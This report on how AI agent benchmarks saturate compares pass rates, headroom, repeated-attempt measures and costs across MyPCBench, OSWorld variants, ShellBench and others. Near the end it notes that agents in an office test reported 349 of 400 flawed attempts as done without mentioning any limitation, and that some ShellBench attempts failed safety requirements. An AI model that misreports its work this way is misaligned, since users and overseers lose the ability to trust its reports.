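A benchmark's top scores can cluster closely together long before they approach 100%. *MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests personal assistants on a desktop filled with the data of one person, Michael Scott, the office manager in the American comedy *The Office*. His computer holds 2,398 emails, 1,812 bank transactions and years of other records across 17 imitation web services. The records are consistent, so a trip to Philadelphia appears in his calendar, bank account, email and messages.

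The 184 tasks come from requests that people made to the assistant OpenClaw. In one, Michael wants to repay a colleague who covered for him. In another, he wants to know what he usually tips on food deliveries. To find the answer, the agent often has to search several services without being told which ones.

An AI judge checks each task against 3 to 13 criteria. The pass rate, labeled "Perfect", is the share of tasks on which the agent meets every criterion, while the "rubric score" gives partial credit. In the June paper, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a pass rate of 55.4% and a rubric score of 81.8%. On tasks that involved seven or more applications, its pass rate was 36%, and GPT-5.5's was 4.5%.

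By 15 July, the record was a 62.0% pass rate and an 88.8% partial score, according to Yutori's *MyPCBench Leaderboard* (2026). Researchers from Alibaba's Qwen team and XLANG Lab set it by running Claude Opus 4.8 for up to 200 steps without a terminal, whereas the official runs had 100 steps and a terminal.

Opus 4.6 had meanwhile risen from 55.4% to 58.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 39.1% to 50.5%. Both models' average step counts were identical to those in the paper, which suggests that someone regraded the old runs. If so, regrading alone gave Sonnet 21 more passes. The new record is less than 4 points above Opus's revised 58.2%.

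The top five pass rates on this list range from 55.4% to 62.0%, a gap of only 1.3 standard errors. Akhtar and colleagues' index is 0.88, higher than for OSWorld, even though the best agent still fails 38% of the tasks. This looks more like stagnation than saturation. The stagnation may not last, because the list is from July and includes no models released later in the year.

### How long half the headroom lasted

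Benchmarks that started at different levels can be compared by how long agents took to close half the gap between the initial best score and 100%. OSWorld started at 12.24%, which left a gap of 87.76 points, so agents had closed half of it when one reached 56.1%. The table uses 100% as the ceiling for every benchmark because the true ceilings are unknown, and it includes only pass rates.

| Benchmark | First best score | Score with half the headroom gone | Time to reach it |
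|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 12.24%, April 2024 | 56.1% | About 16 months |
| OSWorld-Verified, single models using only the screen | 43.9%, July 2025 | 72.0% | About 7 months |
| WeaveBench | 41.2%, June 2026 | 70.6% | About 2 months |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6%, June 2026 | 60.3% | Not reached by late November |
| MyPCBench | 55.4%, June 2026 | 77.7% | Not reached by mid-July |

Progress on OSWorld appears to have sped up. After the first 16 months, agents took about eight and a half months to halve the remaining headroom and just over three months to halve it again, though the last halving depends on one framework's score of 90.2%. Single models that used only the screen sped up much less, taking about seven months for their first halving and five for their second.

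New benchmarks do not always fill up faster than the ones before them, as OSWorld 2.0 shows. After five months, agents had used up about 14% of its headroom, or 27% if Anthropic's modified run counts. WeaveBench came out in the same month as OSWorld 2.0 and lost more than half of its headroom by August, when a new runtime reached 80.7% under somewhat easier conditions.

Part of the difference comes from how well the makers first tested agents. WeaveBench's first scores were well below what existing models could do. The first OSWorld 2.0 results used maximum reasoning effort and up to 500 steps, which probably left less room for quick gains.

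The halving time also depends on the scoring measure. With partial credit, a score of 77.4% would halve the original headroom on OSWorld 2.0. Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% on the modified tasks, which would put the halving time at just over two months, but the best result on ordinary tasks, 73.0%, is still below the 77.4% threshold.

With so few benchmarks, two of which share most of their tasks, nobody can estimate a reliable average or predict when OSWorld 2.0 will fill up. The cases do show that a lot of headroom can disappear within a few months, so a low score at release is weak evidence that a benchmark will still be useful a year later.

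### Whether the work can be handed over

An agent that scores 90% on OSWorld can do many small computer tasks, but an employer needs to know whether it can do a particular person's work. Epoch AI has tested this on its own staff's jobs. In a first round in October, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

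In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged models' results by the standards they apply to human colleagues. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch AI's index of general AI ability, but none of the six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

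Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores overstate how much useful work models can do. Benchmark makers often choose tasks that separate new models from old ones, but these tasks don't measure well how either compares with a professional. They also favour work that is easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on the benchmark.

The second of these reasons clearly applies to OSWorld. A program can check whether a file exists or a spreadsheet cell holds the right number, but it can't easily judge whether a research plan is worth following. Real jobs also require an agent to gather background that isn't in the instructions. OSWorld 2.0 includes some of this, which may be one reason its pass rates are so much lower.

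Epoch AI's test covers one small research organisation, and the October round had only 11 tasks, too few to rank models that score close together. The result doesn't contradict the high scores on OSWorld, because most of the work is different. An agent that is excellent at changing settings and filling in forms could still write a poor research article.

An agent that falls short of an employee's standard can still be useful, since a colleague might save time by finishing a draft that is two-thirds right. The time saved depends largely on how hard the errors are to find. A person can check in seconds whether an agent saved a web page as a PDF, so an agent that fails one time in ten may be well worth using. But checking the reimbursement claim in OSWorld 2.0 would mean going back through the receipts, emails and bank records, which is most of the work of preparing the claim.

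## Ways to keep a benchmark informative

Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes a benchmark that was saturated before its launch. The company, which tests AI models independently, wrote 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. An agent sees only screenshots, acts only by clicking and typing, and earns partial credit for each correct item in the file it saves. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 score 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scores 97%.

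Most of the lost points come from two tasks in which the agent has to follow a drawn line. The top four models score between 99.5% and 100% on the other 50 tasks, so their order depends on those two tasks, which test one narrow visual skill.

### Making the tasks harder

Artificial Analysis revised tasks until a model failed them, removed shortcuts, and expanded the parts of tasks where agents had gone wrong. None of this produced fair tasks that separated the leading models on browser use.

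Revising tasks until a model fails is risky when the model is nearly perfect, because the model also fails tasks that are faulty. Suppose a team writes 1,000 candidate tasks, 20 of which are impossible, and the best agent fails 1% of the others. If the team keeps only the tasks the agent failed, it ends up with about 30, two-thirds of them impossible.

A team can also make tasks longer. Artificial Analysis built 25 banking tasks with a median of 10 source files and a limit of 350 to 900 turns. Long tasks give agents more chances to fail, as the low pass rates on *OSWorld 2.0* show, but they mainly test whether an agent can keep track of a job, which is a different skill from operating a browser.

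A sensible time to stop is when people trying to write harder tasks can no longer find fair ones that the leading systems fail for the intended reason. One team's failure to find such tasks doesn't prove that none exist, and the 52 tasks may still be useful for ranking weaker models.

### Scoring each step

Another approach is to give credit for each step of a task. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, each of which depends on earlier ones. The tasks use 3.45 applications on average, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, and some run on unfamiliar versions of Linux.

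Claude Opus 5 passes 75.7% of these tasks, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The rate is lower because the tasks are harder, not because the scoring is finer. The 75.7% is still an all-or-nothing pass rate, which counts only tasks on which the agent completed every feasible subgoal.

OSWorld-Pro's harder tasks increased the headroom but didn't separate the leading models. The top six score between 74.4% and 77.7%, a gap that chance could easily explain. Weaker models are much further apart. MiniMax M3, for example, scores 75.2% on OSWorld but 28.9% on OSWorld-Pro.

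Counting completed subgoals instead of completed tasks changes the order of the top six.

| Model | Tasks with every subgoal completed | Subgoals completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 89.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.4% | 93.2% |

Luna ranks last of the six on the first measure but leads on the second. If failed tasks had the average number of subgoals, Luna came closer to completing the tasks it failed than Opus 5 did, missing about 27% of their subgoals compared with about 59% for Opus 5.

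With 2,814 subgoals, the score's precision is closer to that of 305 separate tasks than 2,814, because an agent that fails the third subgoal of a task usually can't complete the next six.

Grading each step also takes a lot of labour. People spent more than 5,000 hours labelling the steps of sample runs. For new runs, Wang and colleagues use GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge. Its labels match the human ones on 94.1% of subgoals, nearly as often as a second person's do (95.6%), but its estimate of how much of a task an agent completed is off by an average of 7 points, about the same as the spread among the six leaders. Random errors would largely cancel out over 305 tasks, but scores would still be skewed if the judge were biased towards one model's way of working.

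Step-by-step grading is most useful for finding what has changed. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 have almost the same pass rate, but step-by-step grading shows that the share of drags and pointer movements that made progress rose from 41% to 74%.

Partial credit can also separate agents at the bottom of a leaderboard. On 140 Mac tasks in *MacAgentBench* (2026), two versions of the UI-TARS model each pass 1.4%, but the larger one earns 12.9% of the credit and the smaller one 8.9%. Some of the credit is for leaving existing files undamaged, so an agent that can't do any of the work scores slightly above zero.

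Benchmark makers can also create headroom by adding requirements for a pass, but the added difficulty may have little to do with the main task. In one ShellBench task, the agent has to choose a restaurant and name the files that support its choice. Koc and colleagues report that 828 of 846 attempts chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed solely because they didn't name the required files. The instructions included this requirement, so the failures are genuine, but the 26% pass rate is a poor guide to how well agents choose restaurants.

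### Passing once and passing every time

Repeated attempts make it possible to measure reliability. If an agent attempts each task k times, pass@k is the share of tasks it passes at least once, and pass^k is the share it passes every time. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of passing, the two measures would be:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its individual attempts on ShellBench. The table compares its results over three attempts with what these formulas predict.

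| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| At least one pass in three | 94.7% | 75.1% |
| Three passes in three | 24.4% | 48.8% |

The predictions are wrong because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that passes an easy task once will probably pass it again, and one that fails a very hard task will probably fail again. Astra would get all three of its scores if it always passed 42% of tasks, never passed 22%, and passed the other 36% a little more than half the time. Koc and colleagues averaged the results over five runtimes and three effort settings, so some of these differences may come from the settings.

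The right measure depends on how easily a user can check the work. Passing at least once is enough if a user can recognise a good result and discard the others, as with code that has reliable tests, but passing every time matters more when nobody will check.

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 80 questions about spreadsheets and documents. Its main score, pass^5, is the share of questions a model answers correctly on all five attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 each answered correctly on 64% of attempts, but Opus 5 scored 54% on pass^5 and Gemini 41%. Gemini answered 81% of the questions correctly at least once. By December, Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* listed a different leader for each measure: Inkling 2 Small for single attempts (71.3%), Inkling 2 Mini for at least one success in five (91.3%), and GPT-6.2 Astra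 for five out of five (62.5%).

Requiring repeated success also makes a nearly saturated benchmark look less saturated. Suppose two agents have a 99% and a 97% chance of passing each task, independently on every attempt. Their scores are 2 points apart on single attempts, but 9 points apart on pass^5, which counts only tasks passed on all five attempts (95% and 86%). But averaging the same five attempts would separate the agents just as well, because the added precision comes from running more attempts. On 100 tasks, the gap is about 2.3 standard errors with either method.

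Running a task five times costs about five times as much as running it once, and it doesn't help much if the agent keeps making the same mistake. For four models in the office test, 29% to 54% of the lost credit was on items that the model got wrong every time. Grading errors also affect repeated success more than success on a single attempt. If a grader randomly rejects 2% of good work, a faultless agent's pass^5 is only about 90%.

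### Renewing the tasks

Fixed tasks become less useful as developers tune their agents to them and as people start using agents for other things. In *REALCLAWBENCH*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) drew 281 new tasks from records of 76,155 sessions in which people had used OpenClaw for jobs such as editing files and running commands. For each task, they rebuilt the user's files, rewrote the request to make sense on its own, removed private details and wrote a program to check the result. The best of 14 models passed 65.8% of the tasks.

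The researchers can repeat this process with later sessions and publish each set of tasks as a separate, fixed release. They leave out requests that require subjective judgement, so the benchmark is realistic only for work that a program can grade.

*ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) generates command-line tasks from 17 templates with blanks for details such as a city, a recipient or a due date. A program fills in the blanks and creates the starting files, instructions and checks together. In one task, the agent has to find an outdated next step in the plan for a Seattle release, replace it with the correct one and add a matching calendar event.

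Generating tasks from templates takes little effort, and an agent can't pass a new task by memorising the answer to an old one. It can still learn the pattern, because every task from a template needs similar steps. Most models already passed 90% to 100% of the tasks from two of the templates, and changing the city or the date would not make those tasks harder.

The best of the seven models passed 45.3% of the 362 tasks and the worst passed 35.9%. This leaves plenty of headroom, and Lai and colleagues describe the benchmark as far from saturated. But the top five models' scores are already close together, with a value of 0.88 on Akhtar and colleagues' index. Adding tasks from the same 17 templates would do less to distinguish the models than adding the same number of unrelated tasks.

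The researchers could instead generate more tasks from the templates that separate models best. On one template, pass rates ranged from 17% to 90%, mostly depending on whether the agent checked what already existed before acting. Claude models did much better on this template than OpenAI's models, so giving it more weight would also influence which company ranked first.

Renewing a benchmark's tasks makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. If the best agent passes 66% of one release and a newer agent passes 66% of the next, the new agent may be no better, or the tasks may be harder. Running the old agent on the new tasks would help settle this. If it passes only 55%, the new agent is probably better. This check is possible only while the old model and runtime are still available.

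A score can also change because the mix of tasks changes. Suppose an agent passes 90% of file-editing tasks and 50% of data-extraction tasks. If data extraction grows from 30% to 50% of the benchmark, the agent's score falls from 78% to 70% even though the agent hasn't changed. Lv and colleagues record the mix of tasks in each release, so readers can recalculate the scores with the same weights.

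Differences between versions may already be causing confusion on OSWorld 2.0. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists a pass rate of 44.3% for Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort, while Steel lists 31.4% for a Snorkel AI run of the same model. Revised tasks, revised graders or different settings could explain the gap. If the 44.3% is for the ordinary tasks, less headroom remains than Steel's list suggests.

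Publishers have to choose between keeping scores comparable and keeping tests useful. Artificial Analysis (2026) had held back changes to its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, to keep it stable. In September, it updated the index early because models were improving so quickly, and dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, because it was saturated. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced more of the tests and launched a separate Progress Index to track models' abilities over time on one continuous scale.

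### Putting agents and tasks on one scale

Estimating agents' ability and tasks' difficulty together can put old and new tests on a common scale. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds such a scale for 48 computer science research tasks. In nearly all of them, the researchers delete a published paper's main contribution from its code, and the agent has to write a replacement that beats the original on every measure, such as speed and accuracy. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, passed 58% of the tasks, and no agent passed any of the 16 hardest.

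If θ is an agent's ability and β is the difficulty of one measure, the core of the model is:

chance of beating the original = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β))

The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and 73% when ability is one unit higher. The full model also allows for luck on each run and uses the size of the agent's lead or shortfall, so a near miss is evidence of more ability than a complete failure. Mang and colleagues multiply θ by ten for their published index and set the model Kimi K2.7 to zero.

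The median task is about as hard as the strongest agent can handle, which leaves room for better agents. However, there are only 48 tasks and one attempt at each, so even on a common scale, the 90% intervals for ability are too wide to separate agents unless they are far apart.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which Mang and colleagues adapted, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. The hypothetical scores below show how it can compare two agents that have no benchmark in common.

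| Agent | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Position on the common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | Not tested | 50% | 3 |

On the old benchmark, A's 50% is 0 in log-odds and B's 88% is about 2, so B is 2 units above A. The new benchmark puts C 1 unit above B, and so 3 above A. C's expected score on the old benchmark is therefore about 95%, only 7 points above B's, whereas C leads B by 23 points on the new one. As the old benchmark nears saturation, the new one separates the leading agents, and agents that have taken both allow the scores to be placed on one scale.

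Putting two benchmarks on a common scale assumes that both measure the same ability and that one number can describe it. One number per model isn't enough when the order of two models reverses between runtimes, as it did on WeaveBench, so each pairing of model and runtime should have its own rating on the scale.

Faulty tasks can also distort the log-odds scale near the top. An agent that scores 89% has log-odds of 2.1. If faulty tasks put the ceiling at 90%, the agent completes about 99% of the valid tasks, which corresponds to log-odds of 4.5. The uncorrected figure would seriously underestimate its ability.

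### Cost, time and honest reporting

Agents with nearly equal scores can differ greatly in price.

| Benchmark | Model | Score | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShellBench | GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | $0.19 |
| ShellBench | GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | $1.10 |
| OSWorld-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.4% | $0.51 |
| OSWorld-Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | $9.56 |
| Office tasks | GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | $0.17 |
| Office tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | $2.90 |

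On the office tasks, Opus 5.5 costs 17 times as much as Terra. It also takes about four times as long, an estimated 7.8 minutes per task compared with 1.9, based on how much text each model writes and how fast. These differences matter to a customer, but they don't show which model would do better on harder work.

Cost also depends on the runtime. When Artificial Analysis gave the models code tools instead of a browser, the cost of an attempt fell to $0.94 for Opus 5.5 and about $0.09 for Terra, and the top models' scores rose by 2 to 3 points.

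Some leaderboards highlight the best combinations of score and cost. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Browser-Use* page marks the agents on the "Pareto frontier", meaning no other agent beats them on one measure without doing worse on the other. An agent can qualify with a tiny lead in score. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra would qualify by scoring 1.1 points more than GPT-6.1 Sol, though it costs nearly six times as much. It is better to treat scores as tied when chance could explain the gap, and then compare costs.

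The best agent can also depend on the budget. Mang and colleagues estimated each agent's ability under different spending limits. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led at the smallest budgets, although its costs may be underestimated, and Claude Opus 5.5 led at the largest. Because prices can change even if the model doesn't, benchmark makers should also report the time taken and the amount of text the model reads and writes.

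A saturated benchmark can still measure whether agents admit their mistakes. In the office test, agents lost points on 400 finished attempts, and in 349 of those they reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. A saturated benchmark can also measure safety. On ShellBench, Koc and colleagues found that 11% of the attempts that met every correctness requirement failed a safety requirement.

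### A rule for retiring a benchmark

The following rule checks both conditions for saturation, a crowded top and scores near the ceiling:

1. Run the five best pairings on the same version of the benchmark, with generous step budgets.
2. Estimate the ceiling by checking the leader's failures and setting aside any that came from faulty tasks or graders. If fewer than six genuine failures remain, treat the leader as having reached the ceiling.
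3. Calculate a 95% interval for the gap between first and fifth place, and the saturation index. Treat the top as crowded if the interval includes zero and the index is at least 0.7.
4. Retire the benchmark from ranking the leaders if both conditions hold.

The threshold of six comes from comparing two agents task by task. Suppose a new agent passes every task the leader passes, plus some that the leader fails. If the agents were equally good, the chance that six disagreements all favoured the same agent would be 2 × (½)^6, or about 3%. With five disagreements it would be about 6%, which is above the usual 5% limit. So if the leader has fewer than six genuine failures, even a perfect agent's lead in a single run would not be statistically significant.

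The 0.7 threshold is where Akhtar and colleagues' "high" band begins. The rule also requires the interval to include zero because the index depends heavily on how it treats the number of tasks.

The table applies the rule to four benchmarks, with intervals calculated from total scores.

| Benchmark | Leader's failures | Gap between first and fifth | Saturation index | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
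| Office tasks | Lost credit worth about one task | About 1 point, using fourth place | 0.99 | Retire |
| OSWorld-Verified, August 2026 | 35 of 361 | 7.4 points (2.4 to 12.4) | 0.64 | Keep and check the failures |
| MyPCBench, July 2026 | 70 of 184 | 6.6 points (−3.4 to 16.6) | 0.88 | Stagnated, so keep and improve |
| OSWorld-Pro | 68 of 305 | 2.9 points (−3.9 to 9.7) | 0.96 | Stagnated, so keep and improve |

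The office test's ceiling must be close to 100%, because the top models earned almost full marks with code tools. The other two measures of crowding were designed for pass rates, and the office scores include partial credit. But three models scored 98%, so a more exact calculation would hardly change the decision.

On OSWorld-Verified, the decision depends on what caused the 35 failures. If flaws in the benchmark caused 30 of them, the ceiling would be about 92% and only five genuine failures would remain. The benchmark could still distinguish the leader from lower-ranked agents, but it could no longer show that a new agent was better than the leader.

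MyPCBench and OSWorld-Pro appear to have plenty of headroom, so retiring them would be premature. Their makers could run more attempts, add tasks or look for grading errors that hide real differences.

### Using a full benchmark to catch new faults

A saturated benchmark can still reveal regressions, where an update breaks something that used to work, and high scores make them easier to notice. Suppose a change to a runtime stops an agent from typing accented letters, and the agent's pass rate on 400 tasks falls by 4 points. A drop from 98% to 94% is 2.9 standard errors and would stand out, while a drop from 50% to 46% is only 1.1 and could easily be luck.

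Old benchmarks also help connect new scores with earlier ones, as in the example with agents A, B and C. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* still documents 14 tests that are no longer in its main index, including GPQA Diamond, under the heading "Legacy Evaluations".

For either purpose, the tasks, graders and software have to stay the same. If a task relies on a live website, a lower score might mean only that the website has changed. Developers should also avoid training on a benchmark they use to catch regressions, because an agent could keep passing those tasks while getting worse at similar ones.
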